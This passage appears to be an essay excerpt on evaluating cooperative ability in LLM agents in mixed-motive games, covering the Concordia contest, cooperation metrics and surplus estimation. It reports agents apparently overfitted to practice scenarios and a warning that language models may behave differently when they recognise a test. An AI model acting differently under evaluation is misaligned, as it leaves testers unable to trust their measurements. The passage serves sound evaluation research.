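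In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) tested agents from 25 teams in a cooperation contest. The agents' partners included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. The researchers placed each agent sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and kept the final scenarios secret. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, possibly because they had fitted the agents to the practice partners. A three-partner test would also need hidden variants, such as refusers with different thresholds and takers that learn at different speeds.

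The contest scored the proportion of agents that behaved in ways defined in advance as cooperative, which avoided comparing welfare between players. This works when cooperation has an obvious meaning, as in a strike. In a price negotiation, someone would still have to decide whether accepting a very low price was cooperative.

The main practical difficulty is that the tester must know the surplus. In a laboratory game the experimenter sets it, but Sourbut and colleagues point out that testers will rarely have full knowledge of a game in the real world. Their method estimates agents' cooperative ability from observed outcomes, but it gives only an upper bound and requires seeing the agents act alone and together. If the agents always play the same way, an observer may never see the better outcomes they missed.

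A false disagreement point causes a similar problem. If Ana claims to have another offer worth 80, a 90/10 deal appears to split a surplus of 20 equally and gets the highest possible Nash score. If she has no such offer, she has taken 90% of the surplus.

Setting the values in advance solves this but makes the test more artificial. The games may also appear in a model's training data, which is a familiar problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that language models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that apparent cooperation can come from a lack of strategic skill. An agent that leaves a compliant partner half the surplus may do so because it has not worked out that it could take more, so a tester would need to repeat the measurements as the agent becomes more capable.
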